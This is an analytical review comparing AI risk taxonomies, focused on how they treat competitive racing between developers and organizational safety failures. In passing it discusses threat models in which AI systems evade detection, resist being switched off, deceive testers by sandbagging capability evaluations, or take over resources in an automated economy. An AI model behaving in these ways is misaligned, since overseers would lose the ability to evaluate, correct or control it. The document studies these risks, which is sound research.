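The corporate argument is that thorough testing takes time, and a company that does it loses customers to one that doesn't. Even companies that would like to be careful must therefore hurry to survive. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive declared that "a race starts today". Within weeks, the new chatbot was threatening users. In an internal email, another Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems the company could fix later.

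The fatal cases come from industries other than AI. Ford, losing sales to imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. Boeing rushed to release an updated airliner to compete with Airbus. It added flight-control software without enough testing or pilot training, and 346 people died in two crashes. In 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands. The company had cut back on maintenance and staff training as its profits fell.

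Boeing fits the argument best, because it had one obvious rival and a product it had to release soon. Bhopal fits less well, because a company can lose money for reasons other than competition. Bhopal's neglected maintenance and poor training would also make it a natural example for the organizational category. All three cases are on the list because people died, so they can't show how often companies compete hard without killing anyone.

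Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside then extend the argument from unsafe products to the whole economy. In their account, companies replace workers with AI because their rivals do, and also hand over AI research, perhaps to 10,000 copies of a system that each work a hundred times as fast as a person. People gradually lose the skills they would need to take back control, which the paper calls enfeeblement. Developers' frameworks list automated research as a capability to test for, while Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe it as something competition pushes companies to do.

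### The evolutionary argument

The third argument concerns the kind of AI the race would produce in the long run. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection takes place wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions because companies build different ones, base the next generation on the successful ones and copy their rivals' best ideas. Hendrycks and his colleagues point out that something similar already happened to video recommendation algorithms, because the addictive ones held people's attention and the others disappeared.

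"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" predicts that selection will favor selfish AI systems. It calls a trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the system has any intentions. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the second may earn more and spread further. A chatbot that users like is hard to switch off because they will object.

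Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue that people have only "nominal influence" over the selection of AI, because competition limits their choices. This is their answer to the objection that people do the selecting, as breeders have done with dogs for thousands of years, mostly producing friendlier ones. Their example is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit but took on a profit-making structure in 2019 to raise money. It then lost many of its safety-minded staff to a new company, Anthropic, which also decided that it had to sell products. The evolutionary argument therefore depends on their argument about corporate competition. If regulators could keep competition from penalizing caution, buyers and developers could select for obedience.

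The definition of selfishness is also generous. An AI that takes over somebody's job counts as selfish, even if it does only what its owner asked. With a definition that wide, it is easy to show that selection favors selfish systems, but much harder to show that those systems would resist their owners, which is what the frightening conclusion needs. (That conclusion is that the winner of the race would be neither a state nor a company but the AIs.)

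Still, Hendrycks and his colleagues think an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity never recovers, is more likely to come from a failure to halt these races than from anything else. They don't estimate how likely this is or systematically compare the category with the other three.

### Why accidents need no villain and no rival

Under organizational risks, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue that developers should expect accidents even if nobody means harm or is in a hurry. Models can gain new abilities without warning as developers train them with more resources. Flaws can also stay hidden for years. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do, had a weakness that let amateurs beat it once researchers had found how to exploit it. Nobody has a theory of large AI models as solid as the one engineers have for nuclear reactors.

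*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* takes its general account of accidents from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. One contributing cause there was a maintenance tag that hung over some indicator lights, so the operators didn't notice that a critical valve was closed. Tags and indicator lights are harmless on their own, and few safety reviews would consider them together.

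The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025), whose first chapter reuses most of the earlier paper, explains the theory more fully. Perrow's "normal" accidents happen in systems that are both complex, with so many interactions that nobody can foresee every way they might fail, and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly reaches others. Good management can't prevent every accident in such systems. Safety devices may even increase the danger, because a backup system adds more interactions, and when two monitors disagree, the operator doesn't know which is right.

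Other researchers replied by studying organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which they called high-reliability organizations. Staff there report and study near misses, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely and practice for surprises, and anyone can raise an alarm, whatever their rank. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe the two camps as the prominent sociological schools on organizations and safety. Both have drawn examples from the nuclear industry. The dispute between them is hard to settle, partly because a near miss could show either that the safeguards worked or that the organization was lucky.

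The paper draws on both views. It argues that accidents will happen, so developers should concentrate on keeping them from becoming catastrophes, which a well-run organization can do. This compromise is sensible, but the paper treats Perrow's second property, tight coupling, too briefly. In a tightly coupled system, an accident grows before anyone can intervene. How well the compromise works for AI depends on the accident. If a company releases a model to a few thousand users first, it has time to notice a fault and withdraw the model. But if someone steals the model's weights and posts them online, nobody can get the copies back.

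There is also some doubt about whether AI developers could become high-reliability organizations. According to Hendrycks, critics of the theory point out that air traffic controllers and reactor operators understand their technical processes almost completely, and that those processes have barely changed for decades. AI developers don't fully understand their models and keep replacing them. Critics add that safety is part of what an airline sells, whereas in many other businesses it costs money and slows work. The 2023 paper concedes that the practices are "not a panacea" and asks developers to go beyond them, but gives little detail on how.

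### Safety culture, layers of defense and safetywashing

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside say an organization has a strong safety culture when its members treat safety as one of their main objectives rather than as a constraint on their work. Leaders take safety seriously, individuals feel responsible for it, and people can discuss problems without fear of punishment. Hendrycks and his coauthors also want staff to have a questioning attitude and a "security mindset", which means imagining how an attacker would make the system fail. Reiman and Rollenhagen write in *Safety Culture* that the nuclear industry first used the idea of safety culture to explain Chernobyl, and that investigators have since found a weak safety culture behind disasters from the Piper Alpha oil platform to Fukushima.

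One of the paper's examples is disputed. Hendrycks and his colleagues repeat a former launch officer's claim that until 1977 the US Air Force set the codes for its nuclear missiles to eight zeros. They don't mention that the Air Force denied this, although the denial is in the headline of the article they cite.

In a fictional example, an AI company has hired a chief risk officer only because regulators require one. The officer warns that the next model could help hackers. One colleague replies that competitors have done much less about the problem, another says research is under way, and the officer reluctantly signs off. After a second warning, the chief executive points out that things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns but can't speak publicly because of a non-disparagement agreement, and terrorists later use a more capable model to steal biological and nuclear secrets.

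The psychologist James Reason was skeptical of using psychology to fix a culture like that. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he argued that the effective solutions belong mostly to technical managers and regulators, because these solutions concern the conditions under which people work. On that view, the fictional company should first change who can delay a launch and what departing employees may say, and address attitudes afterward.

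Reason also gave the paper its picture of layered defenses, the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The slices for an AI developer include safety culture, information security, red teaming (paying people to attack the system and find its faults) and monitoring for unusual behavior. In the textbook, Hendrycks suggests that adding a layer will often remove about 90% of the remaining risk. Three layers would then let through

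$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one failure in a thousand. The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that a company rushes one launch in ten, and that in a rushed launch every layer misses 40% of problems instead of 10%. The share that gets through all three is now

$$0.9 \times 0.1^3 + 0.1 \times 0.4^3 = 0.0073$$

A manager who knew only that each layer misses 13% on average would multiply the averages and expect a combined miss rate of 0.0022, less than a third of the true figure. These numbers are also invented, but the mechanism is realistic, since one deadline can shorten the red teaming, the security review and the monitoring. Racing can therefore weaken a company's defenses at the same time, even if each one appears sound.

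Safetywashing means overstating one's commitment to safety. A company might advertise its safety work while employing very few people to do it. Less cynically, it might present an improvement in ability as an improvement in safety. For example, companies train models on users' preferences, which makes them less likely to produce toxic language, but users also prefer cleverer answers, so the same training makes the models more capable and possibly more dangerous. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside want companies to measure both effects and to count research as safety research only if it improves safety relative to general capabilities. This standard would presumably disqualify some useful work, such as making a medical chatbot more accurate, which prevents harm to patients but also improves the chatbot's general abilities.

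### Was Challenger free of competition?

The case for separating the two categories rests mainly on the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing everyone on board. NASA had excellent engineers but launched despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue that the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by then, so NASA had no urgent need to outdo anybody. A model answer for students in *Organizational Risks*, on the textbook's companion website, states that the disaster "was caused by organizational negligence, not competition".

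The 2023 paper describes a launch culture in which keeping up the pace had overtaken safety. Its source for the launch decision is a 1996 book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose account is more complicated. According to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a US government website about patient safety, many people blamed pressure from NASA's management to meet the launch schedule, but Vaughan looked for causes beyond that pressure. She found that knowledge was scattered among groups that tended to keep it to themselves, and that NASA's culture had grown used to test results that should have alarmed people.

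So NASA was in a hurry, though not because of the Soviet Union. It also had some competition, since the shuttle and Europe's Ariane rocket were then competing to launch commercial satellites. Another of the paper's examples has a similar weakness. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The facility supposedly faced no significant competitive pressure, which is an odd description because it was part of a secret biological weapons program in the middle of the Cold War.

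Chernobyl shows more clearly than Challenger that organizations can fail badly without a race. A poorly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test at a state-run power station, and no competitor was trying to build a reactor sooner. Challenger shows that an organization can put itself under the kind of pressure that a rival would. NASA's managers could have postponed the launch without losing a race, though they would have disappointed some people. A company in a close race can't slow down so easily, and that difference seems a better reason for keeping the categories apart than the supposed absence of pressure at NASA.

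### Overlaps and analogies

Hendrycks and his colleagues acknowledge that their four categories overlap. One of their examples belongs to three categories: a race leads a company to save money on information security, somebody leaks its model, and criminals use it to cause a catastrophe. Microsoft's threatening chatbot appears under the AI race as a hurried product and under rogue AIs as a system that its makers couldn't control. The story about the chief risk officer, meant to illustrate organizational risk, also includes an executive who excuses weak safeguards by pointing to competitors.

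These overlaps matter little for a list of things to fix, because preventing any one step in the sequence would help. They cause problems for adding up or ranking the four risks, since the leaked model would be counted three times. The paper's claim that racing is the most likely cause of existential catastrophe has this problem. If a race leads to a rogue AI, it is unclear whether to count the race or the rogue AI as the cause.

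The bigger weakness is that so much of the evidence comes from outside AI. The argument for organizational risks is roughly that engineers understand reactors and still have accidents, so AI developers, who understand their models less well, should expect accidents too. This works reasonably well for estimating how often accidents will happen, but it provides little evidence of how severe they would be. A failing reactor releases radiation, but when OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of a reward, the result was an offensive chatbot and no one was injured. To show that an accident could become a catastrophe, the argument needs evidence about AI that the model itself is dangerous.

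Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, gave a similar warning on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In his summary of a safety-engineering book, he noted that it dealt mainly with mechanical systems and that readers should not expect its conclusions to apply directly to AI. In 2023 there was little other evidence to use, but AI companies have since had accidents of their own, which are better evidence than space shuttle accidents.

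### What the textbook changed

Hendrycks's 2025 textbook keeps the four categories and most of the wording, including the Challenger example. The chapter that presents the categories drops the lists of remedies, and other parts of the book cover each category more fully. The AI race corresponds loosely to a chapter on collective action problems, and organizational risks to one on safety engineering.

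The safety engineering chapter is more critical of the borrowed theories than the paper was. Hendrycks writes that safety engineers now largely regard the Swiss cheese model and similar methods as too simple and out of date, because these methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. But an accident can happen when nothing fails. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because its leg sensors registered the unfolding of the legs as a landing, and the software then switched off the thrusters, as it was designed to do after touchdown. Hendrycks also warns against anchoring on the safety methods of rockets or power plants, which is a little awkward because the book opens its account of organizational risk with a space shuttle and a reactor.

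The chapter also brings racing and organizational failure closer together. It distinguishes the "sharp end" of a system, where the accident happens, from the "blunt end", the general conditions that make accidents likely. If people keep spilling drinks at a crowded party, a bigger room would work better than asking the clumsy ones to be careful. Hendrycks puts both competitive pressure and safety culture at the blunt end, along with regulation, social pressure and the cost of safety measures. This is hard to reconcile with the first chapter, which calls all four categories "proximate causes".

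He also explains how an AI race can turn into an organizational risk. Under competitive pressure, employees skip a safety check. Nothing bad happens, so the check begins to look unnecessary, and they skip another. No single decision makes much difference, but the company drifts toward an accident without anyone having chosen to run the risk. An investigator who arrived after the accident might blame the company's weakened safety culture without noticing the competition that weakened it.

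Hendrycks also reuses the example of the leaked model, which this time ends with a deadly pathogen. He now comments that the race did not lead directly to the catastrophe but contributed indirectly "by amplifying the risk of malicious use". In the first chapter of the same book, the AI race is still a source of risk in its own right.

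## Which other taxonomies trace risk to developers' conduct?

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside gave racing and organizational failure a category each. Other independent writers also blame developers, but they usually feature the two problems less prominently. They might list a rushed launch as one of fifty causes, or as an obstacle to managing risk rather than a risk itself, depending on the list's purpose.

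### A taxonomy of blame

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts AI risks by who is accountable for them. It came out in the same month as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. It covers only harms to society as a whole, and Critch and Russell meant it to include all of them.

Critch and Russell built their taxonomy using fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. An engineer starts with a failure, such as an explosion, and splits it into cases by testing one condition after another. If the branches at each split cover all the possibilities, every explosion will fit one of the cases. Critch and Russell start with harm to society from AI and ask five questions in order, and the first "no" determines the type.

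| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, mainly accountable for creating the AI? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. "Bigger than expected" |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. "Worse than expected" |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
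| Are they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

If all five answers are yes, the harm belongs to Type 6, state weaponization.

Critch and Russell admit that a taxonomy can cover every case without being useful, as would one that sorted harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. They chose to sort by accountability because it bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might help. They also criticize Yampolskiy's grid for assuming that an AI's creators share a single intention. There may be no such intention when several companies' systems interact, a case that Critch and Russell's first question covers.

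### When nobody in particular is responsible

In Critch and Russell's taxonomy, "diffusion of responsibility" covers AI that no single group is mainly responsible for creating. The flash crash of 2010 is a real example, because trading algorithms from many companies together brought the market down. The taxonomy also includes two fictional examples.

In the first, scientists release a free program that answers questions about people from public information, such as their social media posts. Employers use it to reject applicants it rates as likely to be arrested within a year, and some of those people then steal to get by. The police use the program too, and because unemployment predicts theft, they arrest more unemployed people. News of these arrests leads the program to rate the same people as even more likely to be arrested. The scientists, employers and police all contribute to the harm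 without racing anyone.

Competition matters much more in the second story. Several tech companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Businesses that automate negotiate faster and sell more cheaply, while a few others keep their human staff on principle and fall behind. Eventually almost every business has either automated or closed. The automated businesses in construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, and together they can make everything they need.

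In Critch and Russell's "production web", companies are run by software that pursues some blend of profit, size, market share and status, which it learned by imitating human executives. Once the companies no longer need people, they have no commercial reason to protect them, and they begin to use up farmland, drinking water and even the oxygen in the air. By then people rely on the companies for their basic needs and can't agree on when or how to shut them down.

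In their analysis of the story, Critch and Russell write that "competitive pressures" drove people to hand over control, but the pressure falls mainly on businesses that use AI. No developer in the story skips a test or launches early. The story resembles Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's argument that companies will replace workers because their rivals do, and has little in common with their example of Microsoft's hurried chatbot.

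A chatbot released in a hurry would usually fall under a different type, because the first question is whether a unified group created the harmful AI. Suppose two companies are racing and one of them releases a dangerous model. That company counts as a unified group, so all the later questions concern its expectations and intentions. The analysis leaves out its rival, although without the rival the launch might have come months later. Critch and Russell therefore have no category or subcategory for racing between developers or for rushed releases. They mention competition mainly in a remark about the production web.

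Critch and Russell's remedies for Type 1 risks would nevertheless help with racing. They compare these risks to lead in food, which goes unnoticed in a single meal but does damage as it builds up. Regulators test food because individual customers can't. Critch and Russell want a similar regulator for algorithms, reports from companies about their heavy use of computing power, and an institution to monitor how automated systems interact around the world. A regulator with those powers could also restrain every company in a race at once.

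### When the creators know

"Willful indifference" covers creators who expect their AI to do substantial harm and allow it in pursuit of another goal, such as profit or influence. A developer that behaved as Ford did with the Pinto would fit this category but has no obvious place in Google DeepMind's scheme.

Critch and Russell illustrate the type with an imaginary company, X-corp, whose automated system tests small changes to its product and keeps the ones that attract more users. The system learns to gain users by getting existing ones to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that the company has no adequate way to check whether its users benefit. But the strategy is profitable, and there never seems to be a convenient time to change it.

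One employee then arranges for an outside nonprofit to audit the company. The auditors can't understand the testing system, and no regulation requires X-corp to make it understandable. They find no fault, and X-corp continues to harm its users.

The X-corp story describes organizational failure in some detail, including ignored complaints, missing controls and an audit that was bound to fail. X-corp has no competitor in the story. Profit alone is enough to keep it from changing, whereas the executives who ignored the chief risk officer in Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's story could point to what competitors were doing. Critch and Russell want laws and professional norms that would force companies like X-corp to track how they affect their users. They also want AI systems that people can understand, so that indifferent creators find it harder to "look the other way".

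They also claim that indifference makes all the harms in Types 1 to 3 more likely. If employees discover that a product is doing more damage than anyone expected, an indifferent company is less likely to fix it. The claim fits awkwardly with the tree, because it makes willful indifference both a separate type of risk and an amplifier of other types.

The larger difficulty is that the tree depends on what "the creators" expect, though people in the same company may expect different things. At the voice-cloning company, the testers knew the tool was dangerous, but they sent their report to a manager who had already left, and the executives didn't know. That could be Type 3 or Type 4, depending on whose knowledge counts. Critch and Russell fault Yampolskiy for assuming that an AI's creators always share an intention, but in their later questions they make a similar assumption about everyone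 inside a company. Vaughan's account of NASA, where separate groups kept what they knew to themselves, suggests that this assumption fails in the very organizations where accidents are likely.

A company can also avoid the charge of indifference by skipping its fraud tests. It may then honestly not expect substantial harm, so the result counts as "worse than expected", which implies much less blame. Courts often treat deliberate ignorance as a kind of knowledge, and Critch and Russell could change their tree to do the same.

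Some of their other stories involve organizational failure. In one, a social media company generates a huge collection of artificial hate speech to train a detector, and someone accidentally leaks it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside would count the leak as an organizational risk, but in this taxonomy it is Type 2, because the creators never expected the material to affect society.

In another Type 2 story, a fairly careful company gets the same result. It tests an advice chatbot for six months, and almost no user regrets using it. After the release, groups of friends use the chatbot, which tells them all to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. They encourage each other, and many quit their jobs or leave college together. The company didn't rush, but it never tested the chatbot on groups of friends.

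### Putting causes on a list of their own

Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy of harms includes competition, which is a cause. Two works from late 2024 tried to avoid this kind of confusion by separating causes from harms.

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* with the European Union's AI Act in mind. In the Act, "systemic" refers to large-scale harm from highly capable general-purpose models. They searched three academic databases, found 1,781 documents and kept 86. They used these to compile 13 categories of risk, including loss of control, discrimination, environmental damage and concentrated power, and a separate list of 50 sources that contribute to such risks.

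Several of the sources concern developers:

- "Dangerous development races" covers competitive pressure that leads to neglect of safety in AI development.
- "Winner-take-all dynamics" covers competition that could leave a few organizations with large economic and security advantages.
- "Conflicting objectives in design" covers designers and operators whose goals compromise safety.
- "Combination failures" covers harm from regulatory, management and operational failures that occur together.

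Racing between companies has its own entry among the fifty sources of risk. Parts of two other entries cover organizational failure, but neither rushed release nor safety culture has an entry.

The separation isn't complete. "Winner-take-all dynamics" describes a result of competition as much as a cause, and it overlaps with the risk category on concentrated power. Uuk and colleagues list competition between states as a source under "Geopolitical competition for superiority", but also give arms races as an example of a security risk. On their lists, a race between companies is thus only a cause of harm, while a race between countries can also be a harm in itself. This distinction has some merit, because an arms race can make countries less secure even without fighting, whereas a race between chatbot makers does harm mostly through the products they release.

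The list is weak evidence that racing is dangerous. Uuk and colleagues describe their work as a first version based on a rapid review, and they don't judge whether any source of risk is plausible. They don't count how many documents mention each source or match sources to risks, so a reader can't tell which of the 13 risks a development race is supposed to worsen. The list also isn't independent of the earlier taxonomies, because *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* was one of the papers they consulted when choosing their search terms.

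The list is more useful for comparison with the law. Recital 110 of the AI Act names some of the things that influence systemic risk, such as a model's reliability, its autonomy and its access to tools. Nearly all of them are facts about a model or its use. "Release and distribution strategies" comes closest to a developer's conduct, and the recital doesn't mention competition. Uuk and colleagues were trying to support the Act, but they found racing in the academic literature rather than in the Act itself.

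Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) at the AI Standards Lab wrote *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalog of short entries that people drafting safety standards could copy. Each entry describes either a risk source or a measure for managing risk. Most of the roughly one hundred risk sources are technical, such as poisoned training data and prompts designed to make a model misbehave.

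One of the exceptions is "Competitive pressures in GPAI (general-purpose AI) product release". According to this entry, developers in a competitive market might cut corners on safety evaluation and put the time into making their models more capable. This is especially dangerous if more capable models are also riskier, because the same decision then increases the danger and reduces the chance of noticing it. The entry also explains that large models cost so much to build that losing the competition could threaten a company's finances, so the company may feel it has no choice but to put survival ahead of safety.

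Gipiškis and colleagues come closest of these writers to naming rushed release as a risk source, but they list it in a chapter on the impacts of AI, beside misuse by foreign actors, so a cause again appears among effects. They probably wouldn't object to this criticism, because they offer the chapters only as a search aid and consider completeness more important than organization, which is reasonable for a checklist if its users read all of it.

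A second entry involves competition less directly. Developers of similar models may disagree about how cautiously to release them, especially under competitive pressure. If one releases its model without restrictions, criminals can use that one. This weakest-link problem underlies the argument from marginal risk. The catalog labels the entry a risk management measure, presumably by mistake.

### Organizational failure in small pieces

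Gipiškis and colleagues have no entry for organizational failure as a whole, but they list parts of it as separate risk sources, each specific enough for an engineer to check. Three of these concern audits. A developer may choose an auditor it has close ties to, the auditor may lack the skill or staff to test for a particular danger, or the auditor may find a problem but not be allowed to publicize it. Other entries cover poor quality control when companies collect data and missing documentation when they share it.

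One entry on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, describes safetywashing without using the word. According to the entry, safety scores tend to rise with a model's general ability.

Another entry covers models that deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities so that they seem safe to release. Gipiškis and colleagues note that the developer may be responsible, but they worry particularly about AI systems that deceive their testers. They cite the Volkswagen scandal as a precedent. It seems a better precedent for dishonest developers than for deceptive AI, because people at Volkswagen designed the software to cheat on emissions tests.

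Some of the measures deal with how a company is run. One is to set aside enough staff and time for risk management before a launch, since red teaming alone can take hundreds of hours. Another is to give early access to auditors whom the developer didn't choose.

Gipiškis and colleagues discuss safety culture only after the catalog. They describe a "persistent temptation" to move staff from safety testing to product development, because testing is expensive and can delay a launch. They recommend "rigorous internal practices and risk culture" for decisions made under uncertainty. These remarks describe the link between racing and organizational failure better than any catalog entry does. But only the catalog and a short chapter on safety engineering are in the public domain for drafters of standards to copy freely. A committee that copied the whole catalog into a standard would include the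 entry on competition but not the passage on how competition affects safety teams.

### An obstacle to managing risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a better claim than most taxonomies to represent expert opinion, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers. The eight sections of its chapter on risks cover subjects from cyberattacks to jobs, but none is about competition or how companies are run.

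The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses competition in its chapter on risk management, under "market failures", one of four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk. The others are gaps in scientific knowledge, companies' reluctance to share information, and the slowness of institutions. The report argues that a firm can lose customers by doing extra testing, and that countries may face a similar choice, particularly if they think other countries aren't taking precautions. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work in the long run.

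The same heading covers a second problem, which can arise without competition. When AI harms people other than its buyers, the company that made it doesn't bear the full cost. For example, the company that built an image generator doesn't pay for the harm that fake sexual images do to their victims. It would have the same weak incentive to prevent this harm if it had no competitors, so ending the race would solve only part of the market failure.

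Organizational failure gets less attention. A later section says in general terms that culture, leadership and incentives "affect risk management efforts in various ways". It lists internal review panels, ethics boards and trusts as possible remedies, and reports that some researchers think outside audits are needed because voluntary self-governance has limits. It also notes that some governance frameworks protect whistleblowers because so much AI development happens out of public view.

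At the end of its section on human autonomy, the chapter on risks warns that organizations and governments have incentives to deploy AI quickly, which can leave too little time to study how it affects people's skills and decisions. However, the chapter presents this as a difficulty for policymakers and does not list it as a risk.

The list probably omits racing because of the report's scope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and competition isn't a capability. Developers' safety frameworks leave racing out on similar grounds, though the developers' conflict of interest could also explain that omission. A conflict of interest is a much weaker explanation for the report's omission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the reviewers, but the independent writing team had full discretion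 over the content and discussed competition openly one chapter later. Since a list can leave out racing simply because its writers defined risk by what models can do, the omission from developers' frameworks is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest, though it doesn't rule one out.

Carina Prunkl, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lucia Velasco helped write both the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, which lists development races as a source of risk, and the international report, which classes competition as a market failure. They may have changed their minds in between, but more likely the two projects needed different kinds of list.

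| Work | Authors | Sorting principle | Place of racing | Place of organizational failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | Two academics | Who is accountable, and what they expected and intended | Remark, mainly about one Type 1 story | Mostly within the category of willful indifference, with some cases under Types 2 and 3 |
| Uuk and colleagues | Academics and nonprofit researchers, one also affiliated with Google Research | Kinds of large-scale risk, with causes listed separately | One of 50 sources; arms races also appear within a risk category | Parts of two sources; nothing on safety culture |
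| Gipiškis and colleagues | Researchers at a standards group | Stage of development and topic | One risk source, which includes rushed release | Several narrow risk sources; safety culture is a remark |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Independent experts, with advisers nominated by governments | Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks | Outside the list of risks, as a subheading under market failures | Outside the list of risks, as a short passage on risk management |

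## How often is racing listed, how severe do experts judge it, and do companies mention it?

Uuk and colleagues list development races among fifty sources of risk, while Critch and Russell mention competition only in passing. A few examples can't show which treatment is more common. Three studies led by researchers at MIT FutureTech provide broader evidence. Slattery and colleagues counted how many taxonomies list competition between developers. Members of the same team then asked 272 experts how much harm it might do, and searched the public documents of 200 large companies for mentions of it.

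All three studies use the same 24 categories of risk. This makes their results easy to compare, but all three omit any risk that falls outside these categories.

### A fifth of the documents, one percent of the risks

Slattery and colleagues define "competitive dynamics" (category 6.4) as competition by AI developers or "state-like actors" in an AI "race". These competitors are "rapidly developing, deploying, and applying AI systems to maximize strategic or economic advantage", thereby "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". An early draft gave the category a clearer name, "race dynamics and competitive pressure".

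The category appears in 21% of the documents but accounts for 1% of the risks. Only four of the 24 categories appear in fewer documents.

| Category | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Power centralization | 41% | 4% |
| Toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| Governance failure | 27% | 4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
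| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |

The 1% makes racing look more obscure than it is, because a category's share of risks depends on how finely authors divide the subject. Someone writing about chatbots may list hate speech, violence and sexual content separately, so documents that cover toxic content list about five such risks on average. Documents that cover multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, list about nine. Authors who list racing usually list it once, so the 21% is a better measure of how many writers consider it a risk.

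Slattery and colleagues attributed 65% of the risks in this category to human decisions, compared with 38% in the whole database. They attributed 10% to AI systems, and the other 25% had a mixed or unclear cause. They coded 40% as intentional and 45% as unintentional. They classified 20% as arising before deployment and 25% after it, while the other 55% covered both stages or had no clear timing.

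These percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests that the category contains only about twenty risks. If so, the difference between 40% and 45% is a single risk. An even split would make sense anyway, because developers race on purpose but rarely intend to release something dangerous.

### Who lists competition

In their supplement, Slattery and colleagues mark fourteen documents as covering competitive dynamics. (That is 19% of the 72 documents whose risks they could code, so their two tables seem to differ by one document.) The fourteen come from these places:

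- **Universities:** Critch and Russell's taxonomy, and documents led by Scott McLean (University of the Sunshine Coast), Bernd Wirtz (Speyer), Florence G'sell (Stanford), Sam Clarke (Cambridge), Gavin Abercrombie (Heriot-Watt) and Ze Shen Chin (Oxford).
- **Nonprofits:** *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the taxonomies by Uuk and Gipiškis and their colleagues, and a review by Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law and AI.
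- **Government bodies:** papers from a German institute for occupational safety and a Chinese technical committee on cybersecurity.
- **Companies:** a paper whose first author works at Virtue AI, an AI security company.

No large model developer appears on this list, although companies that build models, or their staff, led twelve of the documents in the database. Six come from Google DeepMind and one each from Google Research, IBM, ByteDance, NVIDIA, Salesforce and Hugging Face.

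This could be a coincidence. Suppose that developers were as likely as anyone else to list competition. The chance that all twelve of their documents would fall among the 58 that don't list it is

$$\binom{58}{12} \Big/ \binom{72}{12} \approx 0.06$$

or about one in seventeen. The real evidence is weaker than that, because the calculation treats the twelve documents as independent. Laura Weidinger led three of them, and the later ones developed the earlier ones. Some of the twelve also have narrow subjects. One of the Google DeepMind papers, for example, is about how people misuse generative AI, and few readers would expect it to discuss how developers compete.

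The broadest documents make a fairer comparison. Only five of the 74 cover sixteen or more of the 24 categories. Three of these, by G'sell, Uuk and Gipiškis and their colleagues, include competition. Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* and IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* don't, although both cover failures of governance. Five documents are too few to prove much, but a narrow subject can't explain why these two omit it.

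### Is 21% too low or too high?

Two of the rules for choosing documents probably lowered the count. Slattery and colleagues left out documents about a single category of risk, which would exclude a paper devoted to AI races. They also left out documents that discuss sources of risk only in general terms. This could exclude discussions of racing, which many writers regard as a source of risk and might not call a risk. Slattery and colleagues added both rules after registering their plan for the study, to keep only the most relevant documents. They didn't apply the second rule very strictly, since they included the German institute's paper, *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*.

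Putting each risk into only one category may also have lowered the count. Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis* lists an AI arms race among the risks to society, but Slattery and colleagues don't mark the paper under competitive dynamics. They do mark it under weapons and cyberattacks, where they may have counted the arms race.

But the category is wider than racing. Critch and Russell's taxonomy is among the fourteen even though it has no category for races between developers, apparently because it discusses willful indifference. In a longer description of competitive dynamics, Slattery and colleagues cite it as saying that developers focused on profit may leave the public to bear the harm, as fossil fuel companies have done. A monopoly could do the same without any race. The same description cites the German institute only for the point that the risks of immature systems are hard to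 identify and evaluate.

How Slattery and colleagues found documents also affects the result. The first version of the database had 43 documents, most of them from systematic searches, and five covered competition. The team later added 31 documents recommended by experts and other authors, and nine of those covered it. Some of the added documents date from 2022 and 2023, so the later group isn't simply newer. People who recommend documents to a project on AI risk may just be more interested in racing than most.

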